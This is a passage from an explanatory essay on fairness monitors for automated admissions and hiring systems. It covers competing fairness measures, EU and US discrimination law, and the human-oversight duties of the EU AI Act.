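The argument works if, as it assumes, a numerical measure must represent indecision as equality. It is a weaker objection to a monitor than to a complete ranking of applicants. The monitor only has to check that Bridget and Claire don't get very different scores, and a contract can allow for this by including some tolerance. The problem is more serious for the decision system, because it has already reduced each applicant to one number. The example also supports the conclusion about ranking places, because 20 points can be a real improvement and still be too small to settle a choice.

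Fleisher still wants to keep individual fairness. A clear breach is evidence of unfairness, and compliance is some evidence of fairness, though other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh it.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Fleisher recommends using individual and group measures together, but many computer scientists assume that the two conflict. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes the kind of case they have in mind. An employer finds that its system favours men and adjusts it. A man who is then refused an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who were given one.

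Binns argues that the principles are compatible and that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about the world. Suppose a college concludes that discrimination lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It could aim for equal acceptance rates, or it could build the 100 points into its measure of distance between applicants, so that a 1500 from that group counts as similar to a 1600 from the other. Either way, it would be acting on the same belief about discrimination. If it believed instead that the score gap came from applicants' free choices, it would not have this reason to do either.

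The adjustment is based on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck they could not help. Binns gives the example of two college applicants with the same exam result, one of whom took the exam in a second language. The college might reasonably regard that applicant as better qualified.

Unica's monitor can't do this, because none of the three facts it compares shows who took the test in a second language. Binns is probably right that the principles are compatible, but the university would have to give its monitor facts that the decision system never receives to apply the solution.

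Binns adds a point in favour of keeping Unica. Some people want individual fairness because they think everyone deserves to be judged on their own circumstances. An individually fair system still doesn't do that, because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded facts. A person can also consider circumstances that weren't recorded.

The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian analysed such assumptions in 2016. They distinguish the quality an organisation cares about, such as aptitude for research, from what it can observe, such as grades. Under the assumption they call "what you see is what you get", grades reflect aptitude well, so it makes sense to treat people with similar grades similarly. Under the assumption they call "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in aptitude, so a gap in their grades comes from bias and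 it makes sense to equalise outcomes. A method that is fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other. The university can't tell from grades which assumption is true, because nobody observes aptitude directly. It needs other evidence, for instance about the schools the applicants attended.

Ordinary judgements of fairness seem to depend on similar assumptions. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection tools for patients of two races. When participants had no information about differences between the groups, or learned that separate models for each race were equally accurate, they preferred a tool that was equally accurate for both. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought a final tool that preserved the difference was fairer. The researchers conclude that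 people's beliefs about the causes of a gap shape their judgements. They recruited through an engineering department, student residences and data-science groups, and asked only about diagnosis, so the study is weak evidence of how applicants would want a university to allocate places.

### Group measures that cannot all be satisfied

A group monitor avoids the problem of measuring similarity, but somebody has to choose its statistic, and that choice can determine whether an alert appears. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, ProPublica was right that false-positive rates differed by race, and the tool's defenders were also right that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

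Mathematicians soon showed why. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that a tool cannot in general satisfy both sides if the groups reoffend at different rates. In Chouldechova's version, three numbers determine a group's false-positive rate:

False-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false-negative rate)

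Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not rate high-risk. Suppose precision is 0.7 and the false-negative rate is 0.3 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
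|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffenders not rated high-risk (30%) | 150 | 90 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. To equalise the false-positive rates, the makers would have to let precision or the false-negative rate differ between the groups. All three measures can be equal only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A supplier who promises to satisfy every fairness measure at once can therefore almost never keep that promise.

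The base rates need checking too. If police watch one group more closely, they will arrest more of its members for the same behaviour. Buyl and De Bie point out that nobody can then measure the tool's errors without bias, because some of its apparent successes and mistakes reflect how closely police watched each group.

Balance between large groups can also hide unfairness within them. Suppose a university accepts 25% of lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, and 75% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, and the four groups are the same size. A monitor would find a 50% acceptance rate for each group whether it compared men with women or lighter-skinned with darker-skinned applicants. Checking every combination would expose the pattern, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more characteristics are included, and many would contain too few people for reliable estimates.

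### What unequal error rates can tell us

A monitor may report that a system's error rates differ between groups. In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden used an example of people who hold coins to argue that such a system may still be fair.

Imagine two rooms of 20 people, each with a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 coins have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. A system reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. On average, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails. In room A, the system wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 tails and tails for 1 of the 10 heads. In room B, it makes 4 errors of each kind.

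The error rates differ even though the base rates are the same. Yet the system uses the best possible information about each coin and ignores which room the coin is in, so it does not seem to treat anyone unfairly. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, and rejects most other statistical criteria on the same grounds. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires that, among people with the same score, the predicted outcome occurs at the same rate in every group.

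Real applicants' true chances of success are unknown, so a decision system has to estimate them from earlier students, and it may have worse information about some groups than others. Unequal error rates could come from this defect, or they could arise harmlessly, as they do with the coins. Calibration can't settle which it is, because a system that gave all applicants their own group's average chance of success would be calibrated even though it ignored everything they had achieved.

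In 2020, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended comparing errors between groups. She argued that equal precision concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat people. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, and a false negative may free someone who will. The ratio between these errors therefore shows how a system balances the interests at stake. If the ratio differs between groups, Hellman thinks we have reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it.

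Hedden's coin example shows that such a suspicion can be wrong. The predictions are fair, even though the ratio of false positives to false negatives is three to one in room A and one to one in room B. This doesn't refute Hellman, who claims only that the difference calls for an explanation. The two positions are close in practice, since both suggest that an overseer who gets an alert about error rates should investigate its cause before calling the system unfair.

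The choice between rates and ratios can still matter. In the reoffending table, group A has 150 false positives and 150 false negatives, and group B has 90 of each. Hellman's ratio is therefore 1 in both groups and would give no reason for suspicion. But the false-positive rates differ by 17 percentage points, which would trigger an alert at the 0.1 threshold that Baumeister and colleagues used for COMPAS.

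### Can someone complain about a comparison with an invented person?

Alexa's counterpart is an invented applicant, so he did not take her place. That matters if her complaint is comparative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, justice is comparative when we need to look at other people's claims to know what someone is due, and non-comparative when facts about that person are enough, such as a promise made to them. Comparative principles need a comparison group, and some philosophers limit that group to people who stand in a particular relationship, such as citizens of the same state, which would exclude an invented applicant.

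*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) offers a more lenient test. On its account, unfairness always involves a comparison, which must be with cases the data could really produce. Two systems that treat every possible applicant identically are therefore equally fair, even if they would treat impossible applicants differently. Alexa's counterpart passes this test, because somebody could have her grades and test result but a degree from the next university down. By this test, an alert based on a counterpart whose combination of facts could never occur would not show unfairness.

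On another reading, Alexa's complaint doesn't depend on a rival and would be just as good if she were the only applicant. Justice requires people to apply rules consistently and is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, the opposite of arbitrariness. The counterpart shows which rule the system applied to Alexa. She can say that the system would have let her through if she had gone to a slightly lower-ranked university, and that going to a higher-ranked one is no reason to reject anyone. Ben-David and colleagues would probably call the rejection a mistake rather than unfair, but Unica would have the same reason to look at the score again.

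### Does a high score wrong the person who gets it?

The monitor's other two alerts concern applicants who may have scored too high. John has an average score, while his counterpart scores much lower. Unica checks John's file, finds a notorious online university, poor grades and a test result of 13%, and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, while his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high, but she changes nothing because he would have remained under consideration even with a lower score.

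Biewer and colleagues say that the system treats both men unfairly, in John's case to his advantage. This is odd if it means that the system wronged them both. For Aristotle, the person who suffers injustice has too little of what is good. Ben-David and colleagues likewise require a measure of individual fairness to identify who is mistreated, partly because people who go to court must show that someone harmed them. On this view, any victims of John's high score are other people, such as a stronger applicant who would lose a place to him.

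People who base justice on desert can object to the high score without identifying a victim. *Justice in General* describes a sense of "justice" in which it can be unjust for everyone to get more than they deserve. This would explain why John's score seems wrong even if the university has places to spare, but it would not make John the victim.

Unica has to be more careful with such alerts, because acting on one takes something away from an applicant who has done nothing wrong. She can't tell from the alert which of the two scores is wrong. John's might be right and his counterpart's too low. The evidence in John's own file justified the rejection. The gap between his score and an invented person's would not have been enough on its own.

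### Who may set the contract?

Whoever sets the contract also controls the number of alerts. In the hiring example, doubling the permitted difference would remove the alert about Dana and Ines without changing the decision system. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* objects to this kind of power because the people who control a fairness measure get to decide who deserves equal treatment.

None of the obvious choices should have that power alone. Engineers understand the data, but nobody has authorised them to decide what counts as merit. The university is responsible for admissions, but fewer alerts save it time and embarrassment. Applicants have the most at stake, but Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people disagreed about fairness and tended to judge a system by whether it favoured them. Applicants are also difficult to consult because many people find the technical definitions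 hard to understand.

Biewer and colleagues place duties on developers and on those who can enforce good settings, such as public authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers. They regard choosing suitable contracts as an open research problem. Binns asks for a legitimate and accountable process whose assumptions people can challenge. A reasonable way to combine these ideas is for the university to propose a contract and publish its reasons, with an outside body that can reject it and applicants who can contest it. Unica should not adjust the contract from case to case, because she would then hold applicants to different standards.

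Biewer and colleagues warn that applicants who saw their full results could game the system by copying a better-scoring counterpart. The university could reduce this risk by publishing the contract but not each applicant's counterpart. Applicants could then dispute how much a ranking place should count without learning which small change would have raised their own score.

### Questions for whoever configured the monitor

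- Which facts count towards the distance between two people, and why does each one belong there?
- How many ranking places equal a given difference in grades, and would another defensible answer change the alerts?
- If the decision system lowered every score or rejected everyone, what would detect it?
- Do you assume that gaps between groups in the data reflect real differences or earlier disadvantage, and on what evidence?
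- If the monitor compares groups, which statistic did you choose, which incompatible ones did you give up, and did you check combinations such as sex and ethnic origin?
- Could each synthetic counterpart be a real applicant, and can the overseer tell who, if anyone, is worse off?
- Who approved the settings, who can challenge them, and who benefits if there are fewer alerts?

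## Checking alerts against discrimination law

An alert from Unica's monitor shows a breach of the fairness contract. To decide whether the university has also broken the law, a court would need facts that the monitor never receives. The court would have to determine whether the treatment is connected to a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin, whether the law covers this activity, who is a suitable comparator for the applicant, and whether the university can justify what it did.

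### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on a protected ground. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women discriminates directly. Only narrow exceptions could excuse this, such as when the job genuinely requires a particular characteristic.

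Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A ban on beards at work, for instance, disadvantages Sikh men in particular. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A claim of direct discrimination can rest on how one person was treated, while a claim of indirect discrimination requires a comparison between groups. Unica's monitor compares individuals, as in a direct claim, but gives no information about protected grounds. Group monitors such as FairMon make the kind of comparison an indirect claim requires, but they cannot determine whether the organisation has a good reason for the gap between groups.

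### Grounds and fields that EU law covers

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the widest scope because it forbids discrimination on any ground. Its examples include sex, ethnic or social origin, language, property, disability and age. The article binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law and applies between private parties only in exceptional cases.

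Most claims therefore depend on national laws that implement four EU directives. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, show how unevenly these directives protect people:

| Protected ground | Work | Education | Goods and services | Welfare system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No | Yes, except media content and advertising | Social security only |
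| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

Alexa, whose alert pointed to possible racial discrimination, has the strongest protection, because the ban on racial discrimination covers education. A woman who suspected sex discrimination in the same admissions process would have a harder task. The directive on goods and services excludes education, so she would have to argue that the PhD programme counts as work or as vocational training, which the employment rules also cover. That argument is strong if the university pays its PhD students as employees, and it has some support even if the university doesn't. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* entry on Kelly, a case against University College Dublin, a man who had been refused a place complained of sex discrimination, and the EU's top court dealt with the dispute under the rules on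 vocational training. An applicant who suspected discrimination because of age or disability would need the same argument.

Member states may protect people more widely than the directives require, and many do, so an evaluator has to check national law too. Most of these laws still leave out some grounds of discrimination. Biewer and colleagues cite financial situation and local (as opposed to ethnic) origin as grounds on which private organisations may generally discriminate.

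There is a further gap for combinations of grounds. David Parris, who worked for Trinity College Dublin, complained that a pension rule disadvantaged him because of his age and sexual orientation together. In 2016 the EU's top court held that a rule cannot discriminate on two grounds combined if it discriminates on neither alone. Under this judgment, a university that accepts few darker-skinned women and few lighter-skinned men might not be discriminating under EU law if its overall acceptance rates are equal for each sex and each skin colour. The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, does recognise discrimination on a combination of sex and other grounds, but only in pay.

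### The comparator

The legal definition of direct discrimination covers how another person "would be treated", so a claimant can sometimes use a hypothetical comparator. This comparator should be in the same situation as the claimant but lack the protected characteristic. A synthetic counterpart is also hypothetical, but it serves a different purpose. Alexa's counterpart has no ethnic origin, so the alert doesn't show that her ethnic origin had anything to do with her low score.

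Courts also disagree about how concrete a comparison must be. In the Maniero case, a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed the German state examination in law. A man with a law degree from outside the EU argued that this disadvantaged people by ethnic origin. The EU's top court required a specific comparison and found no evidence that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. A Swedish court allowed a broader comparison, accepting that a job's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

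Alexa might face the same difficulty as the claimant in Maniero. The make-up of her university's student body is a good reason to investigate, but a court would probably want to know which racial or ethnic groups the scoring disadvantages, and by how much.

### Proxies and the CHEZ judgment

The ranking of Alexa's university may act as a proxy, a neutral fact that stands in for a protected characteristic. The main EU judgment on proxies is the Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

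In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company fixed all the meters to pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her.

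The Court held that a rule that applies to a district can be direct discrimination if the company introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though some residents were not Roma. The Bulgarian court could consider, as evidence of such reasons, that the company used high meters only in Roma districts, that it had reportedly blamed Roma people for most of the tampering, and that it treated every resident as a suspect.

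If the Bulgarian court found no such reasons, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, which requires neither a discriminatory motive nor a minimum degree of harm. The company would then have to prove that tampering was a real and continuing problem, not just assert that this was common knowledge. It would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work and that the harm to residents was not disproportionate. The judges indicated that the practice seemed impossible to justify, but left the decision to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

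Alexa would find it difficult to prove direct discrimination. A trained model has no reasons, so a court following CHEZ would examine why people at the university chose the system and kept using it. A claim of indirect discrimination is more promising. If she could show that the scoring put people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, the university would have to justify the scoring. Choosing capable students is a legitimate aim, but giving a much lower score to someone from a slightly higher-ranked university is hardly an appropriate way to do that. The alert would help her most at the justification stage, because it identifies a difference in scores that the university would struggle to defend.

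The Court also held that the ban protects people outside the ethnic group who suffer the same disadvantage alongside it. By that reasoning, a white applicant from Alexa's university might also have a claim.

### When alerts and unlawful treatment come apart

An alert and a breach of the law can occur together or separately. The examples below assume that the monitor works as designed:

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
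|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | A system marks Alexa down sharply because of her university. The scoring disadvantages people of her ethnic origin, and the university cannot justify it. | A private lender's system gives very different scores to two similar people from neighbouring towns. The difference is arbitrary but has no link to a protected ground. |
| **No alert** | An employer's system deducts a few points for each year of part-time work. Similar people get similar scores, but far more women lose points, and the employer cannot justify the rule. | A system scores similar people similarly, using criteria that disadvantage no protected group or that the organisation can justify. |

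The employer's case most seriously challenges the hope that a monitor of individual fairness will keep an organisation within the law. Many of the EU's leading judgments on indirect discrimination concern part-time work, because for a long time most part-time workers were women. A system can penalise part-time work so gradually that no two similar applicants are treated differently enough to break the fairness contract. A monitor that compares groups would be more likely to detect this.

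The lender's case is legally a false alarm, but an overseer whose job is to prevent unfair treatment should still want to know about it. An organisation therefore needs to decide whether it bought the monitor to avoid breaking the law or to treat people fairly, since the two purposes call for different responses to the same alert.

### Why judges' tests resist automation

Wachter and colleagues argue that engineers cannot and should not build the legal test into a monitor, because judges decide the important questions case by case. The researchers call this approach "contextual equality" and regard it as a deliberate feature of EU law.

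A monitor needs a threshold, but EU courts rarely set one. They instead use phrases such as "considerably more" women or a "far greater number". Judges have found a sufficient disadvantage when women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the affected group. In another case, an adviser to the Court suggested that 60% would probably not be enough. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for a long time. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has also accepted a lower threshold for a disadvantaged minority such as the Roma.

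The group to be measured also varies from case to case. When a woman in Berlin challenged a rule on part-time work, the EU's top court rejected figures for Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. In another case, a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule at issue applied only to civil servants there. For an online job advertisement, the result could depend on whether the relevant population is everyone who might see it, everyone who applied, or only those with the necessary qualifications.

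Judges often decide discrimination cases without statistics. They may rely on common sense, as with a ban on turbans, or on the circumstances of the case. Wachter and colleagues think this works badly for decision systems, which can disadvantage people in ways that nobody would guess and that the victims never discover. They therefore want software to produce standard evidence for judges, as a kind of early warning, while judges continue to decide what is lawful.

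### Conditional demographic disparity

The evidence they propose is a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It builds on a simple comparison. There is demographic disparity against women if:

Women's share of the rejected applicants > women's share of the accepted applicants

The conditional version makes this comparison among people who share a relevant attribute, such as grade average or choice of department. It resembles conditional statistical parity, but it compares the makeup of the accepted and rejected groups instead of acceptance rates.

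Wachter and colleagues prefer demographic disparity to a test they find implicit in many EU judgments, under which discrimination requires that most of the disadvantaged people belong to the protected group. That test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees disadvantages 10 of each, Black employees are only half of those affected, so the company passes, even though it has disadvantaged every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

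To see what conditioning does, take a university with two programmes and 100 applicants of each sex:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20% | 20% |
| Programme B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 35% | 60% |

Overall, the university admits women at 0.54 times the rate of men. A group monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would raise an alert, because the acceptance rates differ by 0.24. But within each programme the rates are identical, so the conditional measure shows no disparity. The overall gap arises because most women applied to the programme that rejects most of its applicants.

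Wachter and colleagues find a similar pattern in well-known admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. Weighting each department's figures by its number of applicants changes these shares to 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, a small difference in women's favour.

Before clearing either university, someone has to decide whether it is legitimate to compare people within a programme or department. Under EU case law, the right comparison depends on which rule the claimant challenges and who could correct the inequality. If a woman complains about how the staff of Programme A choose among their applicants, she should be compared with men who applied to Programme A. But suppose she complains that the university gave 60 places to a programme that attracts mostly men and only 20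 to one that attracts mostly women. Comparing people within each programme would then hide that inequality, and the university would have to explain how it allocated the places.

In Alexa's case, a monitor that compared applicants only with others from the same university could never detect that the system penalised universities attended mainly by people of colour. An evaluator should therefore ask who chose the conditions for comparison and whether any of them could be a proxy for a protected characteristic.

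Searching every possible condition doesn't solve the problem, because some small groups will show a disparity by chance. Wachter and colleagues warn that even an unbiased system would then often look biased. They recommend reporting the size of the disparity rather than a pass or fail, and they leave the choice of conditions to courts. Leaving it to courts is sensible in a lawsuit, but a university that sets up a monitor has no judge to consult. In practice it will choose the conditions itself, with the same conflict of interest as when it sets a fairness contract.

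In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth also criticised the assumption that automated discrimination is mainly indirect. They argued that some biased systems discriminate directly, for example when they rely on a proxy that corresponds very closely to a protected characteristic. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination much more easily than direct discrimination. If this argument is right, a conditional comparison could lead a court to ask for a justification where the law allows almost none.

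### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

In a second paper, published in 2021, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided fairness measures into two kinds. They called a measure bias-preserving if a system that reproduced every past decision would always satisfy it. Equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, is one example. Such a system makes no errors when judged against the past decisions, however prejudiced those decisions were. The paper called other measures bias-transforming, including equal acceptance rates, which the system would fail if people had accepted women at a lower rate than men.

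The three researchers argued that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as avoid adding to it, so organisations should have to justify using a bias-preserving measure. The argument is strongest when the data record human judgements, such as past admissions, and weaker when they record something that prejudice could not easily distort. For example, a medical system doesn't preserve an injustice merely by missing a disease equally often in men and women.

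Biewer and colleagues think their monitor is arguably bias-transforming, because it generalises Dwork and colleagues' rule, which the 2021 paper put in that category. The label means only that copying past decisions would not guarantee a pass, and a badly chosen measure of the distance between applicants can still let the old bias through.

### Can an alert shift the burden of proof?

Someone who sues for discrimination rarely knows how the other side reached its decision, so EU law divides the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case). The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. Biewer and colleagues say that a fairness monitor could supply evidence for a prima facie case, which would otherwise be very hard to get from a complex algorithm.

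Three lines of case law help to test the claim. In Enderby, a 1993 case, a speech therapist in a mostly female profession compared her pay with that of pharmacists. A Czech government document on the case reports that, if the two jobs were of equal value, significant statistics showing an appreciable pay gap between them were enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. But according to the case summary *Discrimination*, the national court had to check that the figures covered enough people and did not reflect chance or a short-term effect.

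A single alert about Alexa would fail that check because it concerns one real person and one invented person. A record of all the monitor's alerts might pass, and Biewer and colleagues suggest analysing such records to find out whether the system treats members of some groups unfairly more often than others. To do this, the university, or someone it trusts, would need to know each applicant's group.

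The 1989 Danfoss case concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. Patel explains in a training paper on EU discrimination law that where a pay system lacks transparency, employees may have little to rely on except the average pay of men and women, and the employer must then show that it did not discriminate. Opacity alone did not shift the burden in Danfoss, because the employees could also point to a pay difference between the sexes, and this limits the otherwise attractive comparison with an opaque decision system.

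The third problem is access to information. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Russian-born software developer had applied twice for a job she appeared qualified to do. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. The Court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. However, a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information as one of the facts pointing to discrimination.

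Alexa would likewise have no general right under these rules to see her alert. A refusal by the university to disclose anything might help her case, but she would first need some reason to sue, and she may not know that an alert exists. The university also has an incentive to record its alerts less carefully, because detailed records create more evidence that someone could use against it.

Biewer and colleagues are therefore right that monitoring can help to shift the burden of proof, but an alert will rarely do so without evidence of a link to a protected ground. In Alexa's case, that evidence might be figures showing that applicants from universities like hers receive unexplained low scores and belong disproportionately to one ethnic group.

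### Should the law forbid more to algorithms than to people?

Some alerts concern treatment that is arbitrary but lawful, as when the lender scores neighbouring towns differently. Biewer and colleagues propose that lawmakers consider forbidding all unjustified discrimination by decision systems, while leaving people as free as they are now. The law lets private individuals discriminate on many grounds because it respects their freedom to choose whom they contract with, even for irrational reasons. In the team's view, this freedom protects choices that people make deliberately, so it does not cover discrimination that software has merely learned.

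The proposal is attractive in practice because a decision system can apply the same arbitrary distinction to thousands of people and may single out groups that no lawmaker thought to protect. Under a wider ban, the next step after an alert would be to ask whether the organisation has a good reason for the difference.

The argument from freedom is less convincing, because the freedom belongs to the lender, which exercises it by choosing to use the software. If a lender may lawfully reject people from a certain town by hand, it is not obvious why it should lose this right by automating the policy. A lender could also escape the ban by having an employee approve each output, which would encourage the kind of token oversight that a monitor is supposed to prevent.

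The proposal for a wider ban is most persuasive when nobody chose the distinction or even knew about it. It is less persuasive when an alert has shown the lender the pattern and the lender has decided to keep it. Lawmakers could instead create a narrower duty to investigate such patterns and give reasons for keeping them. The wider ban is only a proposal, so an evaluator should not treat it as current law.

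### How US law differs

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which roughly corresponds to direct discrimination, from disparate impact, which roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination. Unlike EU law, it has a well-known numerical guide, the four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies published for employers in 1978. Under this rule, if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. If the two programmes above were jobs, the overall ratio of 0.54 would be well below 0.8, while the ratio within each would be 1. The rule therefore doesn't determine which comparison to make, and it has always been a rule of thumb rather than a definition of illegal discrimination.

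The federal government has turned against disparate impact as a basis for legal claims. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such cases low priority and review the regulations behind them. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules on racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue on that basis even if federal agencies do not. Anyone who relies on the four-fifths rule should first check its current status, because agencies have been revising their rules since the order.

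University applicants have fewer options. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under the federal rules on race that apply to most universities. A US applicant in Alexa's position would therefore generally have to prove intentional discrimination.

Private lawsuits matter most for companies that sell hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its system. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could itself be liable. In May 2025 the judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but a supplier can no longer assume that only its customers will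 face such claims.

An organisation can also break US law by correcting a disparity in the wrong way. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. An employer that responded to a group monitor's alert by raising the scores of one racial group would run a similar risk. The employer would be safer if it found and removed the fault in the system, such as a penalty for attending a higher-ranked university, and then scored every applicant by the same corrected rule.

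## Checking the duties on oversight and the limits on personal data

Discrimination law concerns how an organisation treats applicants. The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set rules for running a decision system that apply whether or not anyone has suffered discrimination. A fairness monitor can help an organisation follow some of these rules but make others harder to follow.

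### Who owes which duty

The AI Act places most duties on two parties. The provider develops a system, or commissions it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If Unica's university buys its scoring software, the supplier is the provider and the university is the deployer. If the university builds the software for its own use, it is both.

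The Act's list of high-risk uses includes admission to education, recruitment and credit scoring. Four articles matter most to someone judging a monitor for such uses:

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | What a monitor could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | A tool that points the overseer to questionable outputs |
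| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; watch the system; report risks and suspend use | Early evidence of a risk |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that seems to break the Act's requirements | Examples that the provider can reproduce |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | A record of alerts from each deployer |

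Biewer and colleagues argue that a monitor can help before a system is released, while it is in use and after someone finds a fault. They worked from drafts of the Act, where the deployer's duties were in Article 29 and post-market monitoring in Article 61.

Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Unica's monitor helps her notice odd scores, and the synthetic counterpart may help her interpret them. The monitor doesn't let her reverse a score or stop the system, so she needs another way to do both.

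Article 14 also covers over-reliance, but only weakly. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to trust outputs too much, but a person can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on providers here, because over-reliance also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. An alert could interrupt Unica's reliance on the scores, but the absence of alerts could also strengthen it.

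Article 26 makes the university responsible for Unica's position. Her authority matters as much as her training, as a British case shows. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS).

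If the university has reason to think that the system may endanger people's fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must also inform the provider and the public authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. The Act doesn't specify how many alerts amount to such a reason. But a university with many alerts in its log would struggle to claim that it had no reason for concern, so installing a monitor makes this duty more likely to arise.

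An alert helps the provider because engineers can rerun the same two inputs and look for the fault. It does not by itself trigger Article 20, because the fairness contract that was breached consists of settings somebody chose. The provider still has to work out whether the system also fails one of the Act's own requirements.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The GDPR already applies, but the high-risk duties do not yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay first among the changes companies should note. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

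Late standards were one reason for the delay, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In 2023 the European Commission had asked the European standards bodies for technical standards that would include measures and procedures for human oversight. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

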